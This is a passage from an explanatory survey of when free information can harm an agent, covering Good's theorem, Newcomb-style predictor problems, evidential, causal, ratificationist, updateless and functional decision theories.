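If Colin doesn't know the state either, Left is his best choice whatever Rose does. It gives him an average of ⅔ against Top and 2 against Bottom, while Middle and Right each give him an average of ½ against Top and 1½ against Bottom. Rose can work this out, so she chooses Bottom, and both get 2.

If Colin knows the state, his best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, again whatever Rose does. If Rose knows he has this information, she expects 0 from Bottom and 1 from Top, so she chooses Top and both get 1. Colin would therefore turn down an offer to learn the state if Rose could see him accept it.

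In *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games*, Liu adds a third version, in which Colin learns the state but Rose wrongly believes that he hasn't. She still chooses Bottom, and he gets 3. Good's theorem covers this case because, from Colin's point of view, Rose's choice is part of the state of the world, and secretly learning more doesn't change it. The information raises his payoff from 2 to 3 if she chooses Bottom, and from ⅔ to 1 if she chooses Top. In the public version, his payoff falls because his learning makes her switch from Bottom to Top. Predictors, who react to a forecast of what an agent would do, can make information harmful in a similar way.

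Savage's remark that one is free to ignore an observation doesn't help Colin here. He could promise to choose Left whatever he learns, but Rose has no reason to believe him. If she did and chose Bottom, he would get 3 by breaking the promise and only 2 by keeping it. Once she has chosen Top, he still does best by acting on what he knows, which gives him 1, whereas Left gives him ⅔.

Neyman (1991), in *The Positive Value of Information*, objects that such examples compare the equilibria of two different games. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own.) In the second version of Osborne's game, Colin learns the state, but Rose also learns that he knows it. Neyman instead places both situations inside one larger game, and proves that a player can't be worse off at equilibrium when his information improves and no one else's does.

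Osborne's game can illustrate this if Colin learns the state with probability q, and Rose knows q but not whether he has learned it. She chooses Bottom if q is below ½ and Top if it is above. Colin gets 3 with the information and 2 without it if she chooses Bottom, and 1 and ⅔ if she chooses Top. He is better off knowing the state whatever q is, but he would also like Rose to think that he probably doesn't know it. Neyman's result implies that the harm comes from Rose's beliefs about Colin. It doesn't give Colin a reason to accept information when Rose can see him do so.

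Secrecy restores the value of information only for players who maximize expected utility. Liu describes another game in which a player prefers to know less even if the opponent won't find out. That player judges each strategy by its lowest expected payoff over a range of probabilities, so Good's theorem doesn't apply.

In some games, such as two-person zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, information is safe even when everyone knows who has it. A player's equilibrium payoff in such a game is the most he can guarantee himself against any opponent. More information can't lower this guarantee, because he can always play as he would have without it, so Savage's remark is enough here to show that the information is safe.

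*Positive value of information in games* gives a condition under which more information benefits all the players. The condition is that, with the added information, one achievable combination of payoffs is at least as good for every player as any other. That combination is then an equilibrium outcome, and no equilibrium with less information is better for anyone. The condition holds for partners who want exactly the same thing, and for a single agent deciding alone. It doesn't ensure that the players will reach the best equilibrium, since a game can have several.

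The condition is also necessary in one sense. For any range of achievable payoffs in which no combination is best for everyone, there is a game with that range in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. Osborne's game fails the condition when Colin knows the state, because Rose can get at most 2 and Colin at most 3, but no pair of strategies gives both players their maximum.

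## Should the agent look first when its choice is evidence about the state?

Colin's information hurt him because Rose reacted to it. A predictor can react to a forecast of the agent's choice before she has done anything. Her choice is then evidence about what the predictor did, but it can't change it. Decision theorists disagree about how to calculate expected utility in such cases, and the two main proposals give different advice about free information.

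### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already forecast her choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted she would take that box alone. Suppose that the predictor is right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make, and that the agent's utility is the number of dollars she gets.

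*Evidential decision theory* (EDT) evaluates an act by the probabilities of outcomes conditional on performing it:

V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s), summing over states s.

Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. EDT therefore recommends taking one box.

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and holds fixed the probabilities of everything the act does not cause:

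U(a) = Σ P(s) × u(a, s), where the states s describe only things that the act can't affect.

The contents of the opaque box are already settled. If q is the agent's credence that it contains the million, taking only the opaque box is worth $1,000,000q and taking both boxes is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000, so CDT recommends taking both. Fusco explains in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* that as the agent becomes more confident that she will take both boxes, q falls and both acts look worse to her, but the difference between them remains $1,000.

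### A free look into the opaque box

Now suppose the agent may look inside the opaque box before she chooses. If she sees the million, she can take $1,000,000 from one box or $1,001,000 from both. If she sees that it is empty, she can take nothing from one box or $1,000 from both. Once she knows the contents, her choice is no longer evidence about them, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes.

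An agent who follows EDT can foresee that looking will lead her to take both boxes, and that the predictor has probably forecast this and left the opaque box empty.

| What she does | Chance of the million, given that she does it | Value by EDT | Value by CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box without looking | 0.99 | $990,000 | $1,000,000q |
| Take both without looking | 0.01 | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |
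| Look, then take both | 0.01 | $11,000 | $1,000,000q + $1,000 |

She would pay up to $990,000 − $11,000 = $979,000 to avoid looking. An agent who follows CDT takes both boxes whether or not she looks, so she is indifferent to looking. Good's theorem holds for her with a gain of zero, because the same act is best after either signal.

Skyrms used this example to show that the theorem fails for EDT, and credited Ernest Adams and Roger Rosenkrantz with pointing out the failure in a 1980 paper on Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. Skyrms added that the predictor must be just as accurate about people who receive the offer to look. If the predictor had forecast only what the agent would do without looking, and she was going to take one box, she could look, have a 99% chance of finding the million, and take both boxes. Looking would then be worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000.

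Good's formula gives the same $991,000 for an agent who is certain that she will refuse to look and will take one box. The formula weights the signals by her present credences, and her present credence that the box is full is 0.99. But her credence that it is full *given that she looks* is 0.01, so the weights are wrong for an agent who follows EDT. Schwarz makes this point and concludes that the formula isn't a proper application of expected utility theory in such a case.

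Redescribing the states so that they are independent of her act doesn't help, because what she sees if she looks still depends on her act. Suppose the states are "the forecast is right" and "the forecast is wrong", with probabilities 0.99 and 0.01 whatever she does. Taking one box still has an expected value of $990,000, and taking both has an expected value of $11,000. But if the forecast is right, she will see a full box if she goes on to take one box and an empty box if she goes on to take both.

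The companion result also fails for EDT. Before she looks, the best plan according to EDT is to take one box whatever she sees, which is worth $990,000. But if she conditionalizes on what she sees and then follows EDT, she takes both boxes. This difference matters more when a predictor reacts to the whole policy.

### Why CDT seemed safe

Skyrms argued that Good's theorem holds for CDT in general. For the version of CDT due to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, it carries over directly from Savage, because both theories assume that the state and the act together settle the outcome. Skyrms's own version lets them settle only the chance of each outcome. An act's expected utility is then

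U(a) = Σ P(s) × [Σ P(c | a & s) × u(c & a & s)],

with the outer sum over states s and the inner sum over outcomes c. Skyrms gave two conditions that are together sufficient for the theorem. For every act, state, outcome and signal e,

(I) u(c & a & s & e) = u(c & a & s), and

(II) P(c | a & s & e) = P(c | a & s).

Condition (I) is that the signal doesn't change how much the agent values any outcome, which is one sense in which the information is free. Condition (II) is that the signal bears on what her act would lead to only through what it tells her about which state is actual.

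Skyrms thought that (II) holds whenever someone applies the theory properly. A state is supposed to include everything outside the agent's control that affects the chances of the outcomes. Suppose a patient treats "this drug helps 60% of people" as a state, and then learns from a test that she has a gene that makes the drug useless. The test result changes the chance of recovery within that state, so (II) fails, but only because the state was too coarse. She should have divided it by whether she has the gene. If the states are fine enough, only (I) remains to check, so on Skyrms's view CDT never rejects information that is really free.

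### When looking is itself evidence

Skyrms's two conditions concern what the agent sees, not what she can infer from the fact that she looked. In *Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory*, Maher (1990) called an act *symptomatic* if it is evidence for a state that it has no tendency to cause. He showed that CDT can recommend against a free observation when the act of observing is symptomatic.

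*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) simplifies Maher's example. A psychologist named Finkelstein put a quarter in each of two closed boxes, one black and one white. The agent may bet that the quarter in the black box is heads up. She gains 50 cents if right and loses $1 if wrong, so she will bet only if her credence in heads is above 2/3. Before deciding, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein predicted whether she would look, and if he expected her to, he left the quarter in the black box heads up.

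To see why she might refuse, suppose the quarter in the black box has a 90% chance of being heads up if she looks and a 10% chance if she doesn't. Suppose also that the two quarters match 80% of the time. She doesn't yet know whether she will look, and she thinks heads and tails are equally likely.

If she doesn't look, her credence in heads falls to 0.1, and she declines the bet. If she looks, looking itself raises her credence to 0.9, and what she sees then moves it to 0.97 or 0.69. Both are above 2/3, so she bets either way. But looking can't turn over a coin that is already in the box, so under CDT she evaluates looking with her present credence of 1/2. With that credence, the expected utility of always betting is ½ × 50 − ½ × 100 = −25 cents, so she should be willing to pay almost 25 cents to avoid a free and accurate look.

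The quarter in the white box gives her useful information. By her present credences, the best plan is to look and then bet only if that quarter is heads up, and this plan is worth 10 cents. But she knows she won't carry it out. Maher showed that CDT never recommends against a free observation if the agent can control her later choices. He also showed that CDT can even favour taking one box in a Newcomb problem that is followed by other choices, if the agent knows she will go on using CDT.

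Schwarz's "Rain" is a simpler case of the same kind. The agent will take either a black box or a white box, and may first look out of the window to see if it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, there is $1 in the black box and nothing in the white one. Otherwise there is $2 in the white box and nothing in the black one. Her credence that the predictor expected her to look is 1/2.

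If she doesn't look, she will take the white box, which by her present credences is worth ½ × $2 = $1. If she looks, she will become confident that the predictor expected it and take the black box, which by the same credences is worth ½ × $1 = $0.50. CDT therefore tells her not to look, and values not looking at 50 cents more than looking. The weather is irrelevant to what the boxes contain. Going to the window would be just as bad if it were too dark to see out, provided the predictor treated that as looking.

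An evidentialist would refuse too, since people who look get about $1 and people who refuse get about $2. So refusing in Rain doesn't seem irrational. But the case does refute the claim that an agent following CDT never refuses free information. Skyrms's conditions must also require that the agent's choice to look is not itself evidence about the state.

### Could CDT take the evidence into account?

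Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes to change CDT instead. An act is *ratifiable* if, supposing the agent will perform it, no alternative has a higher causal expected utility. *Principled ratificationism* forbids acts that are not ratifiable. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proves that, under certain assumptions, this theory never forbids a free observation, even a symptomatic one. The proof assumes, among other things, that the agent regards her later credences as well founded, that looking doesn't change her payoffs, and that her final choice is not evidence about the state.

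The proof amounts to applying Good's inequality to the credences the agent would have on the supposition that she looks. In the Finkelstein example, her credence in heads on that supposition is 0.9, which makes looking and then betting worth 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 100 = 35 cents. Declining the bet is worth nothing, so looking is ratifiable.

Dziurosz-Serafinowicz assumes that looking is evidence about the state and that not looking isn't. These can't both hold for an agent who is unsure whether she will look, because her present credence in a state is an average of her credence given that she looks and her credence given that she doesn't. The theorem still holds, since its proof uses only the credences conditional on looking.

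Sometimes looking is the only ratifiable option. Suppose Finkelstein is less reliable, so that the chance of heads is 60% if the agent looks and 40% if she doesn't. If she looks, she will now bet only when the quarter in the white box is heads up. Even supposing she won't look, this plan is worth 4 cents more than declining the bet, so not looking is unratifiable.

The repair has two problems. In Rain, both options are ratifiable. If the agent supposes that she will look, she thinks the money is in the black box, which she would take only after looking. So the theory permits her to look, even though people who look typically get half as much as people who don't. The theory can also rule out every option. In Andy Egan's example, someone can press a button that kills all psychopaths. She would like a world without them, but would much rather leave them alive than die herself, and she believes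 that only a psychopath would press the button. Whichever act she supposes she will choose, the other looks better, so neither is ratifiable.

### Middle Knowledge

In Rain, looking is evidence about the state, whereas in Schwarz's case "Middle Knowledge", the evidence is what the agent would choose without any information.

A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes, black or white, the agent would take if she had no reason to prefer either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone who saw where the money went hands the agent a note that is supposed to name the box. The agent is 90% confident that the note is right. Schwarz argues that by CDT she should not read it. She can expect to find the dollar if she picks a box without reading the note, but can expect only 90 cents on average if she reads it, because she will then take the box it names.

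Good's formulas give a different result. Before she picks, the agent doesn't know which box she is disposed to take, so her credence is 1/2 that the dollar is in the black box and 1/2 that it is in the white one. The formula therefore values choosing now at 50 cents, compared with 90 cents for reading the note. This inequality is correct, but she expects to get a dollar if she chooses now, because whichever box she picks will contain it. Fusco calls choices like this "nice", meaning that whatever the agent does, she will then believe she did better than she would have by doing anything else.

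So her own unprompted choice is better evidence of where the money is than the note, and she loses that evidence by reading. Savage's remark that one can always ignore an observation doesn't apply, because once she has read the note, she may no longer know which box she would have picked. If she could settle on a box first and remember it, she could read the note safely, because she would be sure the dollar was in that box. Reading is harmful only because the note is less reliable than the psychologist. If the psychologist were right 80% of the time, she should read it.

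### Schwarz's repaired theorem

Schwarz tried to find out what a correct version of Good's theorem must assume. The idea is to evaluate looking and not looking as acts in their own right, and to keep track of what the agent supposes and what she learns.

Let N be choosing now and L be learning first. Write P[N, a] for the agent's credences after she supposes that she chooses now and then supposes that she takes act a. For EDT, supposing an act is conditionalizing on it. For CDT, it leaves unchanged the probability of everything that the act doesn't cause. For every act a, signal e and outcome o, Schwarz's two conditions are

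(i) P[N, a](e) = P[L](e), and

(ii) P[N, a, learn e](o) = P[L, learn e, a](o).

The first is that each signal has the same probability whether she learns first or chooses now, and whichever act she would choose now. The second is, roughly, that she is as likely to get a given outcome by taking an act after learning e as by taking it when e is true but she hasn't learned it.

For EDT, the conditions explain each case. In Newcomb's problem, the chance that the box is full is 0.99 given that she takes one box without looking and 0.01 given that she looks, so (i) fails, as Schwarz says. For CDT, Schwarz attributes Rain to a failure of (i) too, but this seems to be a mistake, because looking out of the window has no effect on the chance of rain. If the signals are "rain" and "no rain", (i) holds, and so does (ii), because neither supposing that she looks nor learning about the weather changes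 what CDT assumes about the boxes.

If the signal included the looking, as in "I looked and it is raining", it would have probability zero when she doesn't look. Then (i) would fail for every ordinary observation, including the friend's truthful report about the weather, so (i) would no longer distinguish harmful observations from harmless ones.

The fault seems to lie in an earlier step of the derivation, which assumes that after looking, the agent will choose the act that is best by the credences P[L, learn e]. In Rain, these credences still give each forecast a probability of 1/2, because under a causal supposition, looking is not evidence of what the predictor did. She would take the white box if she chose by these credences. But once she has looked, she conditionalizes on having looked, becomes confident that the dollar is in the black box, and takes that box. The derivation implies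 that looking costs her nothing, but it costs her 50 cents.

Schwarz noticed a similar problem in the step that values choosing now, and used it to explain Middle Knowledge. That diagnosis is correct. Both conditions hold for CDT in that case, and the error is to equate the value of choosing now with the value of the better act. In an April 2026 comment on Schwarz's post, a reader asks whether the step that values learning first has the same problem, since choosing now is the special case of learning first with only one possible signal. Rain suggests that it does.

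| Case | What fails for EDT | What fails for CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem with a look | Condition (i) | Nothing, and the agent is indifferent |
| Rain | Condition (ii) | She won't choose by the credences that the derivation gives her after looking |
| Middle Knowledge | Conditions (i) and (ii) | Choosing now is worth more than either act on its own |

The repaired theorem therefore works better for EDT than for CDT, because an evidentialist evaluates acts with the same kind of credences she will have after performing them. But she also violates the theorem's conditions more often.

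### Learning from one's own deliberation

An agent can learn about her choice by thinking about it, since leaning towards an act is evidence that she will perform it. Richard Jeffrey and Ellery Eells explored whether this could lead EDT to recommend taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor works by detecting the agent's inclination. Once she knows her inclination, taking both boxes gives her no further evidence about the prediction, so EDT recommends taking both.

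Skyrms objects that, under EDT, it may be irrational for her to use this knowledge. Noticing her inclination is a free observation, but she can foresee that it will lead her to take both boxes, which would be bad news. She has the same reason to avoid noticing it as to avoid looking in the box. Requiring her to choose only ratifiable acts would therefore conflict with EDT.

For CDT, Skyrms thought such a requirement almost follows from Good's theorem, since an agent who uses whatever her deliberation reveals is using free information. It doesn't strictly follow, because deliberation might not end. Suppose a demon has put $1,000 under box A if it predicted that the agent would choose B, and $1,100 under box B if it predicted that she would choose A. The agent is not allowed to choose at random. If she leans towards B, she concludes that the money is under A, but if she then leans towards A,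 she concludes that it is under B. If she starts with an even chance of choosing either, B is worth $550 to her and A is worth $500. She would do better to take B at once than to go back and forth until she loses her chance to choose.

Skyrms doesn't count this as a failure of the theorem, because the demon's victim may never choose. Likewise, an agent who could always get more free information, and always waited for it, would never act.

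### Does refusing to look count against EDT?

The title of the philosopher Michael Nielsen's 2024 paper, *Only CDT Values Knowledge*, states the causalist's claim. Any such theorem has to exclude Rain and Maher's example, where CDT also refuses a free observation. Still, the refusal in Newcomb's problem seems worse, because the agent pays up to $979,000 to avoid finding out what is in a box, although she knows that finding out can't change the contents.

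David Lewis charged in 1981 that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". Wells makes a related charge about rationalization in *Evidence and Rationalization*, using the example of a student who should study for a test but doesn't want to. Wells suggests that the student can't do anything now to make it true that she shouldn't study, but argues that if EDT is correct, this kind of rationalization is possible and sometimes advisable. The agent in Newcomb's problem seems to do something similar. She knows that, according to EDT, she should take both boxes if she looks, whether she sees the million or nothing. By not looking, she makes taking one box the rational choice according to EDT.

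An evidentialist can answer that this argument relies on the sure-thing principle, which is unsafe when an act affects, or is evidence about, which case is actual. A driver could reason that she will either have an accident today or not, and that careful driving is unnecessary if she won't and useless if she will. She would be wrong, because careful driving makes an accident less likely. Causalists agree about the driver, because her driving affects the risk. They deny that the same objection applies when an act is merely evidence, so the two sides are back to their original dispute about Newcomb's problem.

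The evidentialist can also point to the results. Of 100 people who refuse to look and take one box, about 99 get the million, for a total of about $99 million. Of 100 who look and take both, about one finds the million, and the group gets about $1.1 million in total. The causalist replies that most of those who looked already had an empty box in front of them, and that everyone who took one box gave up $1,000. Both descriptions are accurate, but neither shows which comparison matters.

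Isaacs and Levinstein criticize EDT, but they don't think this is the best case against it (*Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, 2024). In their version, the experimenters will show the agent what is in the opaque box unless she pays them $1, and EDT recommends paying. They point out that she is protecting herself from a later choice that she now expects to be worse. If she could commit to taking one box whatever she saw, she would have no reason to pay. An agent who follows CDT refuses to look in Maher's example for the same reason. The refusal is therefore hard to count as a separate objection to EDT. If taking one box is right, it is reasonable to pay a small amount to make sure of doing so, and if it is wrong, EDT is already mistaken in recommending it before anyone offers a look.

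Isaacs and Levinstein propose a different test, in which no later decision is at stake. Kidnappers have tossed a fair coin to decide whether to torture John or free him. John sees a light in each of two rounds. The light is red with 90% probability if they will torture him and 10% if they won't. Whenever he sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure that any later light is red too. He forgets the first round before the second, doesn't know which round he is in, and is certain that he will always respond to a red light in the same way.

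John now sees a red light. If he doesn't pay, his credence in torture is 90%. If he is someone who pays, there are two possibilities. Either the first light was red and the second is red regardless, in which case the chance of torture is 90%, or the first was green and the second is red, in which case it is 50%. His credence is therefore between 50% and 90%, so under EDT he should pay. Under CDT he should keep his dollar, because paying doesn't protect him and only makes red lights a weaker sign of torture.

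This example fits Lewis's charge better, because John pays only for better news, but an evidentialist can still dispute it. Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge that John's credences depend on how one should reason when one doesn't know what time it is, which is controversial. On one view, seeing red tells him only that at least one of the lights is red, and EDT then gives him no reason to pay. They also report that Arif Ahmed, a defender of EDT, would call a theory ostrich-like only if it recommended changing one's beliefs directly, for example by taking a pill that makes everything seem fine. EDT doesn't recommend that, because taking such a pill is no evidence that everything is fine.

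## What if a predictor reacts to the whole policy?

In Newcomb's problem with an optional look, an agent who follows EDT can protect herself by refusing to look into the opaque box. If both boxes are transparent, she can't refuse, because she sees what they contain before she chooses, and she can only decide how to respond. The predictor now forecasts that response, so the forecast depends on her policy and not just on the act she ends up taking.

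### Two transparent boxes

In the *transparent Newcomb problem*, the small box always holds $1,000. The large box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor forecasts that the agent would take only that box after seeing that it is full. Otherwise, the large box is empty. The forecast is right with probability q.

*Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses this version, in which the predictor forecasts only what she would do if she saw the large box full. A forecast of whether she will take one box can be ill-defined if it doesn't specify what she sees. Either forecast would come true for someone who would take one box if the large box is full and both if it is empty, and neither would for someone who would do the reverse.

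The signals are "full" and "empty", and there are four policies. The table gives their prior expected utilities for a predictor who is right 99% of the time.

| Policy | Chance of seeing "full" | Prior expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| One box if full, both if empty | 0.99 | $990,010 |
| One box always | 0.99 | $990,000 |
| Both always | 0.01 | $11,000 |
| Both if full, one box if empty | 0.01 | $10,010 |

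The best policy is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010, and always taking both boxes is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. The best policy is worth more whenever the predictor's accuracy q is above about 0.50025, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Suppose the agent sees the million and conditionalizes. As with the look into the opaque box, her choice is no longer evidence about the contents, so EDT agrees with CDT that she should take both boxes for the extra $1,000. The two theories also agree on this if she sees that the large box is empty. An agent who updates and then follows either theory will therefore always take both boxes. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) puts the expected winnings of both kinds of agent at $11,000. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares also conclude that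 both agents would take both boxes, and say that the predictor foresees this and leaves the large one empty.

Let f be a policy and let U(e, f) be the expected payoff, after signal e, of an agent who has that policy. Her prior expected utility is

V(f) = Σ P(e | f) × U(e, f), summing over signals e.

In the standard case, P(e | f) is the same for every policy and U(e, f) depends only on the act that f assigns to e, so the sum is separable. With transparent boxes, P(e | f) depends on the policy, so the sum is no longer separable. If the agent would take both boxes on seeing "full", taking both on seeing "empty" adds $990 to her prior expected utility. If she would take one box on "full", taking both on "empty" adds only $10, because she will rarely see "empty".

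An agent's plan for a signal can matter even if that signal never arrives. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so for her that signal has probability zero. Her plan still costs her $999,000, whereas in the standard case a plan for a signal with probability zero makes no difference.

### A choice the agent doesn't face

Separability can also fail when the policy has no effect on the signals. Vladimir Nesov gave the simplest example in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). A trustworthy predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. On tails, it asks the agent for $100. On heads, it gives her $10,000, but only if it predicts that she would have paid on tails. She learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, when paying would cost her $100 and gain her nothing. Yet the policy of paying has a prior expected utility of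 ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, while the policy of refusing has an expected utility of zero.

This assumes that Omega is never wrong. If it is right with probability r about both kinds of agent, paying is the better policy whenever r is above 0.505. *Updateless Decision Theory*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted the problem, says that agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse when Omega asks, but would see the value of agreeing if someone asked them beforehand. These agents are dynamically inconsistent even though they conditionalize correctly. Conditionalizing ensures dynamic consistency in the standard case, but only because the payoff in each state depends solely on the act the agent takes there.

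The signals in Nesov's problem are "heads" and "tails", and each has probability ½ whatever the agent's policy. Her act on tails changes the payoff on heads. One could treat this as a change in probabilities by counting "heads and Omega pays" and "heads and Omega doesn't pay" as separate signals. But however the signals are described, her chance of seeing tails stays at ½, whereas an agent who would take both boxes on seeing the million makes it unlikely that she will see it.

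### What the updating agent leaves out

Suppose policies f and g differ only in the act they assign to signal e. The difference between their prior expected utilities has three parts:

V(f) − V(g) = P(e | g) × [U(e, f) − U(e, g)] + [P(e | f) − P(e | g)] × U(e, f) + the change in the terms for all other signals.

The table gives the parts for the two problems, assuming the predictor is right about the boxes 99% of the time and Omega is never wrong.

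| Part of the difference | One box instead of both on "full" | Paying instead of refusing on "tails" |
|---|---|---|
| Change in the payoff after that signal | −$10 | −$50 |
| Change in the chance of that signal | +$980,000 | 0 |
| Change in the terms for other signals | −$980 | +$5,000 |
| Total | +$979,010 | +$4,950 |

An agent who has updated on e compares U(e, f) with U(e, g). She learns the sign of the top row this way, but ignores the rows below it. In the standard case those rows are zero, so ignoring them does no harm.

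### Updateless decision theory

In *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, proposed a theory that takes all three parts into account. He asked what decision algorithm an artificial agent should have. The algorithm receives all its memories and sensory data as input and returns an output. Its designers also give it a list of programs, each a complete description of how the world might run, and a utility function over the ways those programs could run. If the agent's preferences about one program don't depend on what happens in the others, the list amounts to a probability distribution over possible worlds, with a utility function for each.

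These probabilities stay fixed when an input arrives. The algorithm doesn't set some of them to zero and rescale the rest. It can leave a world out of its calculation only if it never receives that input there and the world is logically independent of its output.

To assess an output, the algorithm works out its *logical consequences*, which are everything that follows from this algorithm returning this output on this input. They include what happens wherever a world runs the algorithm, and wherever something else computes the same answer or makes a forecast that depends on it. In Dai's model of the counterfactual mugging, the program runs the algorithm on one side of the coin and a prediction of the algorithm on the other, so the output "give $100" has consequences on both sides. With Nesov's stakes, the agent pays if this output raises the probability of the favourable prediction by more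 than one percentage point.

In Dai's original theory, the agent chose a single output for the input it had received. In 2010 he described a problem that this version seemed unable to solve. Two copies of the agent receive the inputs 1 and 2, and each must answer A or B. Each gets $10 if their answers differ and nothing otherwise. A copy that considers only its own answer has no reason to favour either, and since both copies reason alike, they are liable to give the same one. The policy "A on 1, B on 2" solves the problem, and both copies can arrive at it. Dai therefore changed the theory so that the agent chooses the whole mapping from inputs to outputs.

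McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, writes the revised rule as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E), summing over histories E.

Here f is a policy, E is a history of how all the listed programs might run, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements f. The algorithm finds the best f before it uses any input, then returns the output f assigns to the input it received. This is the updateless agent defined earlier, with M explicitly representing how the world depends on the policy.

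M stands for "mathematical intuition", the least developed part of the theory. No real agent knows all the logical consequences of an output. Dai assumed that some subroutine would supply reasonable probabilities, and listed how to build one as an open problem.

Choosing among policies isn't enough to make an agent take one box. Suppose the predictor has already acted, and the agent evaluates policies causally, with a fixed credence c that the large box is full. Always taking both boxes is then worth $1,000c more than taking one box on "full" and both on "empty". So she takes both boxes, even though she hasn't updated on anything. If she could adopt a policy before the forecast, CDT would favour the one-box plan, because adopting it would help cause the forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* therefore treats Yudkowsky and Soares's theory, functional decision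 theory (FDT), as combining updatelessness with a different notion of causality.

An agent who follows FDT and sees the million asks what would happen if her decision procedure returned "both boxes" on the input "full". She reasons that the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. So she evaluates taking both boxes by imagining a situation that contradicts what she sees.

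In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate with such suppositions. If the procedure returns "one box", then it is mathematically false that it returns "both boxes", and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. It is also unclear what to hold fixed, such as whether a procedure that gave a different answer here would also give different answers in other decision problems. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who takes both boxes in this problem, which is an ordinary claim that could be true.

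That seems to be enough for the transparent boxes and the counterfactual mugging, where the problem description specifies how the forecast depends on the policy. Schwarz's objection is more serious when an agent must work out for herself who is predicting her and how accurately.

### When updating and updateless agents agree

Dai gave an example in which an agent that never updates still behaves like a good Bayesian. An urn contains five red and five white balls. The agent watches someone draw them one at a time, and before each draw it states a probability that the next ball will be red. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appeared. The updateless agent treats all orders of the balls as equally likely throughout, and looks for the best answer to give after each possible history of draws.

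Take the history "one red ball". Half of all the orders begin with red, and in 4/9 of those the next ball is red too. If the agent's policy is to answer p after this history, the history contributes

½ × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log (1 − p)]

to its prior expected score. The best value of p is 4/9, which is also the credence of someone who conditionalizes on having seen a red ball. The factor of ½ is the prior probability of the history, and it doesn't affect which p is best.

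The two kinds of agent agree here because the urn meets two conditions. First, the policy doesn't affect the probabilities of the states or which signal arrives in each, so the agent's answers can't change the order of the balls. Second, the payoff in a state after a given signal depends only on the act assigned to that signal, so each answer gets its own score. When both conditions hold, and the agent receives each signal at most once, V(f) becomes the sum used to prove the companion result. The two agents can then differ only in how they break ties and in what they would do after signals with a prior probability of zero.

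Separability alone doesn't guarantee that updating agrees with the best policy. Each term in the sum must also be a fixed probability of a signal times the expected utility of the act after it. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver who is good at reading people will take her to town only if he expects her to pay him when they arrive. If dying in the desert has a utility of zero, her prior expected utility has a single term, which depends only on what she would do in town, so the sum is trivially separable. But the probability in that term isn't fixed, because her chance of reaching town depends on whether she would pay. The best policy is to pay, although an updating agent who has reached town keeps her money.

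The conditions are sufficient for agreement but not necessary. A predictor who is right 50.01% of the time does react to the agent's policy, but so weakly that the extra $1,000 matters more, and both kinds of agent take both boxes. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) reports a simulation with a similar threshold in the original Newcomb's problem, where the agent doesn't see inside the large box. The learning agent chose its probability of taking one box. With the experiment's payoffs, taking one box was better if the predictor's accuracy was above 55%, and taking both was better if it was below, and the agent consistently chose the better policy. It had full information about the payoffs, so the result shows that it could calculate the best response, but not that it could discover how a predictor behaves.

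At an accuracy of exactly 55%, every probability of taking one box was equally good. In other problems, a random policy can be better than any fixed one. Suppose a predictor can detect the agent's probability of taking one box on seeing "full", and fills the large box whenever that probability is at least ½. If she tosses a coin to decide, she expects $1,000,500, while always taking one box gives her $1,000,000 and always taking both gives her $1,000. Randomizing can never beat the best fixed policy in the standard case, but it does here because the predictor responds to the probability she chooses.

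Without separability, good policies are also harder to find. An agent who chooses between two acts after each of ten yes-or-no observations can face 2,046 histories. If separability holds, she can choose her act for each history separately. Otherwise she may have to compare 2²⁰⁴⁶ policies, far more than any computer could examine one by one.

### Can looking harm an updateless agent?

Ahmed and Salow's argument for Conditionality gives an updateless agent enough reason to look without Good's theorem, and it requires neither separability nor conditionalization. A constant policy chooses the same act whatever the signal. As long as each constant policy is worth as much as the same act without looking, her best policy is worth at least as much as her best act without looking.

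If the large box is opaque, her best plan is to take only that box, which is worth $990,000 on average if the predictor is right 99% of the time. If both boxes are transparent, she can still take only the large box whatever she sees, for the same $990,000. She can gain another $10 on average by taking the small box when the large one is empty. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* makes the same comparison and finds that an agent who follows FDT does better with the extra information. An updating agent who follows EDT would pay up to $979,000 to keep the large box opaque.

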